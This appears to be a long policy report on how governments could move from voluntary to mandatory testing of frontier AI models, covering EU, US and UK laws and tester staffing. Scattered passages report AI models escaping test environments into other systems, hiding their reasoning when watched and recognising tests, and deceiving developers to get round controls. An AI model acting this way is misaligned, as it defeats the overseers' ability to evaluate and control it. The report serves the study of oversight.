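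These findings complicate the case for a credible legal threat but don't contradict it. The bargaining model uses the threat to explain why a company signs, while Short and Toffel studied whether it behaves well afterwards. A company that signs only under duress has good reason to do the minimum, so the government also has to keep checking. The promises Anthropic made under pressure in June 2026 may therefore need closer monitoring than promises made under less pressure.

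### How the choice of volunteers can mislead

Suppose the ten best-run factories out of 20 join a voluntary scheme. They were already going to cut pollution by 40%, and the others by 20%. Even if the scheme has no effect, a simple comparison will show members cutting pollution by twice as much. SRCC lists this as a drawback of voluntary programmes, since the best performers are more likely to join.

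Researchers try to correct for the problem by estimating what made companies join or by following the same facility before and after it joined. No correction is perfect, because managers may join when they already know they will soon have a cleaner production line.

Whether a voluntary scheme leads to binding law or prevents it can also depend on who responds to the scheme. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases on average. But it found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities that had previously complied with the law, and not among those with worse records, even though regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities on average.

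Good results from Anthropic and OpenAI, the first companies to sign agreements with CAISI, are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave. Legislators might see the volunteers doing well and wrongly decide that a law is unnecessary. Or they might pass one and underestimate its cost, because they have only seen the voluntary scheme tried by companies that already had large safety teams and were willing to cooperate.

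### Conditions that favour passage into law

Most of this evidence concerns whether voluntary schemes reduce harm. Very little of it measures whether they lead to legislation.

There is fairly good evidence that a credible threat of regulation gets companies to take part in a voluntary scheme. Bargaining models predict this, and Héritier and Eckert found it in two industries. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises a study in which the threat of regulation significantly reduced emissions while voluntary commitments had little effect. But the same threat can help companies prevent a law, because it gives them a reason to offer concessions. It makes legislation more likely only if ministers keep working on a bill after the companies have signed, as British governments did with new drugs and embryo research.

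There is good evidence that shared data can show whether a scheme works. Compulsory emissions reports let outsiders test both Responsible Care and 33/50, and the chemical industry tightened its programme after the results came out. The claim that such data also make a law more likely is reasonable, because legislators can hardly act on a failure that nobody can see, but it rests on argument rather than evidence.

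The case for outside checks also rests on evidence, though most of it is indirect. Responsible Care did poorly without them, and Short and Toffel found that facilities kept their promises better under heavy inspection. It is harder to show that outside checks also help a law pass, because the two British schemes that had them began when ministers were already considering legislation.

The case for a fixed review date rests mainly on argument rather than evidence. Fleckinger and Glachant describe an agency that loses interest in a law once companies have made some improvements. A date set in advance would make the agency reconsider the law anyway, using the test results and the list of companies that had refused to take part. A legislature could also let binding rules begin on that date unless it voted to stop them. That would raise the chance of a law, but it would also make companies willing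 to concede less in a voluntary agreement, since they could no longer expect the agreement to prevent binding rules.

The case for a regulator that keeps its staff also rests mostly on argument, though the FDA's long preparation for the 1938 drug law offers some support. An AI agency that lost its testers every year or two might still have their reports, but it would have trouble telling legislators which tests had worked, which companies had resisted testing, and why.

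## How do current laws and bills move from voluntary to required AI testing?

By December 2026, European Union law let officials test frontier models and order them off the market, though those powers were only four months old. Three American states had passed laws requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk. Congress had four bills or drafts that would require outside reviews of frontier models. Britain had no bill, more than two years after its governing party promised one.

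### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that offer a new general-purpose model in Europe to document it and publish a summary of what they trained it on. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train.

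The Act leaves open how many tests are enough and which results are acceptable. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some details. A company that signs and follows the code has an accepted way of showing compliance, while one that refuses has to persuade the AI Office by other means. In Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, companies accept a voluntary agreement to avoid a law that may never pass. The Act had already passed, so each company only had to decide whether following the code was easier than proving compliance on its own.

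Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the AI Act.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down which risks it considers unacceptable and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception allows for a possible shortage of evaluators in Europe.

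Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself if it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer is complying. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may hire outside experts for the work. The Commission can order a model's withdrawal and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

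Developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, so if the Office is slow or short of staff, the release goes ahead and officials review it afterward. This suits an inexperienced regulator, because its mistakes and delays don't hold up products. But the public bears the risk in the meantime, and an order to withdraw a model does little once people have downloaded its weights.

A phased law can also be delayed. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported in April that European negotiators were working on amendments that would postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force in April. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge whether the Office will use its powers well, or whether it has the expertise to defend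 a test result against a company that disputes it.

### Disclosure laws in the American states

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill was so controversial that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

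California's SB 53 requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it. Those companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use in-house, which is more than the American testing agreements are known to require. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. New York's law is similar but sets the reporting deadline at 72 hours.

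These laws in effect turn the voluntary Seoul promises into legal ones, but neither state has to test a model. If a developer promises to run a certain test before each release and then skips it, the attorney general can sue without deciding whether the model was dangerous. The state therefore needs a team that can read a technical document and compare it with what the company did, and such a team is much easier to recruit than AISI's.

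But a company that publishes a vague framework makes few specific commitments that it could break. In the 2025 review of 12 companies' frameworks, none scored above 35%, which suggests that this is a serious weakness.

The state laws may also define incidents too narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that they tie many reportable incidents to actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But on a strict reading, they might not cover a model that left a test environment and entered another company's systems without hurting anyone. Several models did roughly that in 2026, and a testing agency would badly want to know about such cases.

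The fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the state laws cap fines at between $1 million and $3 million, whereas the federal draft it compares them with allowed $1 million per violation per day. A three-month violation could cost about $90 million under that draft.

Illinois has gone further than the other two. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The law still leaves the checking to a private firm, but the developer no longer evaluates itself.

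CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A developer can presumably reuse much of its paperwork in the EU, California and New York. That makes disclosure rules easy to extend to other jurisdictions and gives a future testing agency a common set of documents to start from.

### A legal basis and more money for CAISI

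Congress could strengthen CAISI without giving it any power over developers. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre would evaluate AI systems and develop guidelines, which would remain voluntary.

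The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill on CAISI on June 25. By mid-September, neither that bill nor the committee's other AI bills had reached the House floor. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

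A budget of $100 million would be ten times CAISI's appropriation for 2026 and more than the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs for all its tasks. However, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year after authorising it, and the White House asked for just $28 million for 2027.

A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly change its purpose. It would do less to protect the director's independence. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, so a future director could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did. Under the draft, CAISI would also still depend on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

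### Four federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, contained the safety rules from their June draft. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how that version would work. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report when it deploys the model. The bill adds duties for two groups of larger companies, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

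- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence.

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold very little would escape the strictest checks, even though its model could be as dangerous as a competitor's.

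The verification organisation would have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. If the organisation found such a risk imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

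The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or in-house use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only by showing that the danger still existed. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model for an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had more trouble taking Fable offline with an unexplained export control, though it might have argued that foreign access was a different kind of danger.

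Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who has not formally backed the new version. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. Politico reported that the new one would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, and would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

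In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system that bars the sale of advanced models without approval. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to examine the models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as effectively formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison fits what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6, though under a licensing law companies would presumably know whose approval they need.

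The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they were released or used in-house. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

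Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, on November 10. The NSA would review a model before its first release and after any substantial modification, looking for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, and would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before going ahead, MeriTalk reports. The bill goes well beyond June's Executive Order 14409, which lets developers decline a review.

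| Law or bill | Who examines the model | What starts the examination | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | The developer's own duties, or doubts about compliance or risk | The European Commission, after release |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | The developer's own framework | Nobody under these laws |
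| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private organisations | Ongoing oversight of the developer | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | A planned release | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Planned release or in-house use | The Commerce Secretary |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | First release or a substantial modification | The government, if the developer ignores the NSA's recommendations |

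Other proposals are less developed. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan would have NIST write safety standards and require audits before release, with continuous testing by both government and independent experts (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it again in January, so her plan may matter more than better-known bills.

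### Government testers or private verifiers

Supporters of private verification think the government will never keep up by writing detailed rules. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the idea across the country, wants licensed organisations to compete at finding better ways to measure risk. The government would set one public goal and revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. Private bodies can also pay market salaries and hire foreigners, which CAISI can't do.

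Competition among verifiers could help or hurt, depending on who hires them. Under FRONTIER, the developer hires the verifier. A verifier that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be fast and agreeable, and a developer that dislikes a finding can look for another firm when the contract ends. To counter this, the bill prohibits misleading reports and has Congress's auditors examine every year whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. These protections would probably catch a verifier that lied, but they are less likely to catch one that never asked the hardest questions. Boeing's experience suggests that this second danger is more common when a company's own contractors or employees do the government's checking.

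The bill would also have private firms decide whether a model's benefits outweigh the danger that it could help someone make a pathogen. That decision is political, unlike the technical task of working out whether the danger exists. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to refer the model to the Secretary.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private assessment market is worth building for only roughly five frontier laboratories. It argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Gottheimer says outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearance argument is strongest for tests involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

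The same institute warns that a compulsory test run by CAISI would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run it. Under the SAFE draft, for example, placing five evaluators at each of six leading developers would take 30 people, about as many as the whole centre employed in July, leaving nobody to build new tests or check the results. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to view its problems as the company does.

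Fathom objects that FRONTIER gives officials few tools until a catastrophe is imminent, and wants them to be able to push a company to close a gap earlier. Supporters of government testing might share this complaint. The bill is again missing the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Its daily fines cover failures to follow its procedures, but a company could follow every procedure and still run a serious risk that wasn't imminent.

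A third arrangement would be a single private regulator for the whole industry. In July, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers with their funding and under government supervision. With only one regulator, developers could not choose a more lenient one. But they would fund it, and because there are so few of them, each would have considerable influence over it.

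The government could run the tests that depend on classified knowledge and let private firms audit whether a company secures its weights and follows its own framework. The government would still need enough testers of its own to repeat some of the private work, as the FAA learned with the 737 MAX.

### When the government is late

The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model and allows an extension of another 30. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may deploy the model. The 60-day maximum matches the period the FDA had under its 1938 law, which also let products through by default.

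Default approval protects developers from a slow agency and gives the agency a reason to prepare. It could also turn a compulsory test into a formality. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, so the NSA could not expect to finish a new test in time if it started designing one when a model arrived. If three developers submitted models in the same month, which is quite possible at the current pace of releases, some reviews might lapse for lack of staff. Much would depend on whether the NSA could stop the review clock, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

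Under the MONITOR Act's licensing rule, developers have to wait for approval, so an understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Companies and their customers would then press the regulator to approve models quickly. Default approval would also require enough testers, because a shortage would let models be approved without being examined.

The SAFE draft deals with the staff shortage by delaying most of its measures until 18 months after it becomes law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the embedded evaluators would not have to start work until September 2028. That would give CAISI time to hire them, provided Congress also supplied the money. Without the money, CAISI could reach the deadline with many legal duties and hardly more staff than it has today.

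The exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency, which would start almost immediately. The Secretary would have that power before the standards and most of the evaluators meant to inform its use were in place. There is a reason for this order, since an emergency could happen within the first 18 months. But during that time, a Secretary would decide much as Howard Lutnick did in June, with whatever advice was available.

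A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would let the government learn more directly by requiring developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme from the beginning. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would use the programme's data and lessons to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The options to study include nationalising the technology.

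This design would require developers to take the test before anyone had to define a passing mark. The government would also learn from reluctant developers, whereas a voluntary scheme mostly attracts cooperative ones. However, the programme's evidence could be out of date by the time Congress acted on it. Congress could also ignore even an excellent report, because its recommendations would not be binding.

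All these bills lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the sponsors can reintroduce their bills in friendlier conditions. But the 56 Democratic votes in the Senate fall short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. A testing law will need some Republican support, which is one reason Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE draft matters. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties.

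Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The 18-month wait could therefore change, as could the parts that trouble Republicans, including the freedom the proposal leaves to the states, which Jacobs describes as "a floor – not a ceiling".

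### Britain and the powers of AISI

The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 it had not introduced a bill. An opinion piece that month, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), blamed competing priorities for the delay and proposed AISI as the regulator because of its technical expertise. It also called for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, which goes much further than compulsory testing.

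AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, made the question more urgent with a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated November 29, 2026. AISI published it the next day, at Burnham's request, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors wrote that AI's capabilities could, on the current course, outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

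The warning strengthens the case for legal powers, because a law could require companies to supply the evidence behind the internal estimates the directors had to rely on. But a law can't produce a safety technique that works. If nobody knows how to show that a much stronger model is under control, a required test could at best reveal that the model isn't under control or that the developer doesn't know whether it is.

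Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the world was close to a dangerous tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the principles he wants in the compact, including prompt incident reports and independent experts who can check how developers manage risk. For now, Britain asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluations.

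Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. A compact would also need the agreement of the United States, whose president has dismissed international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Parliament could act sooner on its own, but its law would apply only to companies that do business in Britain.

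The best argument for giving AISI legal powers is that it depends on developers for access to their models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported the government's reply that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. One developer's cooperation does not make up for another's refusal, since the withheld model may be the dangerous one. A legal right of access would at least give a refusal consequences.

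It might not have changed the outcome in September, however, given the White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers. A company given conflicting orders by the two governments would probably obey the US government, which could shut down its main business. It could then delay its British launch to avoid breaking British law.

Making AISI a regulator could also damage what it does well. A company that now lets AISI switch off layers of its safeguards would be more careful about what it showed AISI if the findings could lead to a fine, and would want its lawyers present. Many of AISI's staff came for the research and might not stay to write enforcement notices and defend them in court. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

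These drawbacks are real, but the FDA reviews drugs with its own scientists and still gets far more data from companies than any AI tester does, because the law requires companies to provide it. Developers may be frank with AISI partly because it can't punish them, but they can also stop being frank whenever they want.

Parliament could give testing and enforcement to different bodies. American aviation works somewhat like this, with the National Transportation Safety Board investigating accidents and recommending changes while the FAA makes and enforces the rules. AISI could have a legal right to examine any frontier model offered in Britain, including its safeguards and test records, and another regulator or a minister could decide what to do about the findings. The split would preserve some of the trust between testers and developers, though companies would know that the decision-maker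 would see the results. The law would also need to require the decision-maker to consult AISI and publish reasons for ignoring its advice. Otherwise, AISI could have as little influence as CAISI had over Fable.

A right of access could come fairly quickly, because AISI already has staff who know what to ask for. A power to block releases would require ministers to define what level of danger is unacceptable, and AISI has so far avoided labelling any model safe or unsafe.

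## Can government testers keep up with the pace of AI?

Postponing mandatory tests helps only if a government's testing capacity grows faster than its testing workload. In the United States in late 2026, that looked doubtful. The White House's 2027 budget request would roughly double CAISI's staff if Congress granted it in full. But Anthropic was already improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR, a non-profit evaluator that had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

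Hiring testers also takes time. In the Federation of American Scientists' timetable for its larger testing centre, the 80 to 150 technical staff would join between months 12 and 18, and the centre would reach full capacity after that.

### A staffing calculation

A simple formula gives the number of testers an agency needs:

testers = (models per year × person-weeks per evaluation) ÷ weeks each tester can give per year

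The middle input, staff time per evaluation, is the hardest to find. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish it, and IFP budgets for evaluations without giving a figure for each one. CAISI's record suggests a rough ceiling. It completed more than 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026. If 30 people had worked only on evaluations throughout that period, for 40 weeks a year, each evaluation would have taken a little over 50 person-weeks on average. The true average must be lower, because the same people also built tests and wrote guidance.

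If six developers each released four frontier models a year, the agency would have 24 models to evaluate. If each evaluation took 20 person-weeks and each tester had 40 weeks a year left after holidays, training and meetings, the agency would need 24 × 20 ÷ 40 = 12 testers.

Twelve people is a small team, and even CAISI has more staff. IFP's full budget for the centre includes $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI and running evaluations. That would pay for about 39 people, though some would study foreign AI instead of testing models.

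However, developers don't release models evenly over the year. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. That is as many as the calculation allows each developer for a whole year. The fourth, Neon, replaced a model that Google had introduced only on October 1.

If the government has 30 days to review each model, the limit in June's executive order, a tester who works 40 weeks a year can do about 3.3 weeks of work in that time. A single evaluation would therefore occupy six testers for the whole month.

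The autumn releases show how quickly the need for testers can grow. If Google had spaced its four models evenly and each had gone through a 30-day review before release, two of them would have been under review in late October. So would Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Those four reviews would have needed 24 testers, not counting reviews of models from the other four developers.

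| Models in one 30-day window | Testers needed at 20 person-weeks per evaluation | Testers needed at 40 person-weeks per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the yearly average) | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 48 |
| 6 | 36 | 72 |

Some of these evaluations would overlap. If Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as their predecessors did, evaluating the second would take less work. But testers are less interchangeable than the formula implies. A biologist can't take over a cyberattack test in a busy month, so the agency may run out of one kind of specialist while others have time to spare.

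An agency that hires enough people for the busy months can have its spare staff build new tests in the quiet ones. IFP also expects the people who built the first tests to move on to running them. That works only if the tests last, and AISI's cyber tests haven't lasted long. An agency that moved its test-builders to reviews every autumn might be using outdated tests by spring.

### What more staff can't fix

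Even a large team of testers still can't measure some abilities reliably. One reason is that a model's score depends heavily on the software around it, which lets it run programs, use files and check its work. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model scores 12.8% on SWE-sweep, a programming benchmark, with a minimal set-up and 39.0% in Google's own coding tool. A government tester with only the minimal set-up would have measured about a third of the higher score. Better software could also make a model more dangerous months after it passed a test, without any change to the model.

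Other tests barely exist. IFP describes testing for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and measuring how well models resist attack as open research problems. It thinks many more researchers could usefully work on them. But nobody can promise a legislature that researchers will solve them by the time a law takes effect.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, researchers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Repeating the same tests with three times as many people would not have settled whether it was safe.

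Testing at release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a developer uses a model in-house. Testing every important in-house version would catch more of these dangers, but it would increase the number of models in the staffing formula, perhaps several times over.

Finally, developers keep changing their products after a test. They may fix a weakness the testers found, as Anthropic did with Fable's safeguards, and the fix then needs its own test. They also release variants. Google planned to give selected defenders a version of Neon for cybersecurity work within days of the main launch. Testers who had evaluated only the ordinary version would know little about how dangerous the cybersecurity version could be in the wrong hands.

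### The cost of waiting

Some forecasters think very capable AI will arrive before governments have time to build up a testing agency. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

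Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's work at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August forecasts had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

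Even if the SAFE AI Act draft became law in March 2027, its 18-month delay could leave companies without government evaluators until September 2028, after all those dates. Some of the harm might also be irreversible by then. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and maybe the model itself, and an American testing law couldn't undo that theft.

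The argument depends on forecasts that have changed a lot in a year. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had just pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. By April the group was moving its dates earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AI to replace a company's programmers by mid-2028 instead of late 2029. The November forecast moved the dates earlier still. The forecasters wrote it quickly, warned that it might contain modelling errors, and could not fully explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

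These reversals are a reason to distrust any predicted year, but they don't show that waiting is safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He argues that a good plan has to work whether the critical events come in 2027 or later. Apart from its emergency power to halt a model, the SAFE draft would not work if they came in 2027. A law could work in both cases by giving testers access to models immediately and adding standards as the tests improve.

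### Early tests and rules that can change

The usual reply to the forecasters is that a bad test can be worse than none. A faulty test may lead customers and legislators to believe a model is safe without good evidence, or may keep a model off the market for no good reason. If the law had required a verdict on Astra, the testers would have had to guess.

This is a good argument against an early pass mark but a much weaker one against early testing, because officials can examine a model and report that they don't know whether it is safe. It also doesn't follow that companies should decide. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects contested judgement calls whenever a government considers blocking a model, given the state of the science. He still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

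Governments can also revise their rules as they learn. This supports passing binding rules now and correcting them later as much as it supports the loose initial rules that supporters of waiting prefer. Since Congress would probably be slow to amend a statute, the law should make testing mandatory and let an agency change the tests.

### Using AI to do the testing

AI could reduce the number of person-weeks each evaluation takes. Running a test already takes little labour, and most of the work is in trying set-ups and reading transcripts. AI systems could try many set-ups in parallel and flag the few pages of a transcript that a human needs to read. If they had done half the work, the four reviews in October would have needed 12 testers instead of 24.

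Standard test platforms could save more work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced its AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. An agency can run a test like that on each new model with little extra labour, at least until the models become too capable for it.

But AI helps developers too. If it halves the work of each evaluation but lets developers release twice as many models, the agency needs as many testers as before. The agency may also get AI's help later. Developers can use a new model the day it finishes training, while government testers have to obtain access first and, for classified tests, have to run the assisting AI in a secure facility.

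An AI grader also needs checking. It might make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if the same company built both. People therefore have to repeat some of the grading by hand, and they alone have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Automation seems most useful for reducing the staff time spent on routine tests, so that the agency's experts can work on new dangers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

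In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his proposals was for outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. This continuous access would let them follow a model through training, check whether the company kept to its own safety practices, and report incidents.

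Evaluators with ongoing access inside an AI company would already know a model when the company announced its launch. This would spread their work more evenly over the year and reduce the need for extra staff in busy months. They would also see in-house use and late changes. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows the value of this inside access, because no test of a finished model could have revealed how much faster the company was building the next one.

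Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in practice they have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. Because the arrangement is voluntary, evaluators can do little about this except complain or leave.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring and bank supervision. Bank supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no comparable penalties to back it. The objection seems right about enforcement, though METR's published findings did change what forecasters outside Anthropic believed. A government agency could combine access like METR's with legal penalties if it had enough staff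 to place at every developer.

### Slowing development to gain time

A government can also try to reduce the demand for testing by slowing AI. On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. It is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better successor without people understanding the results. The adjustable wait is a good example of a rule that officials can revise without returning to Congress.

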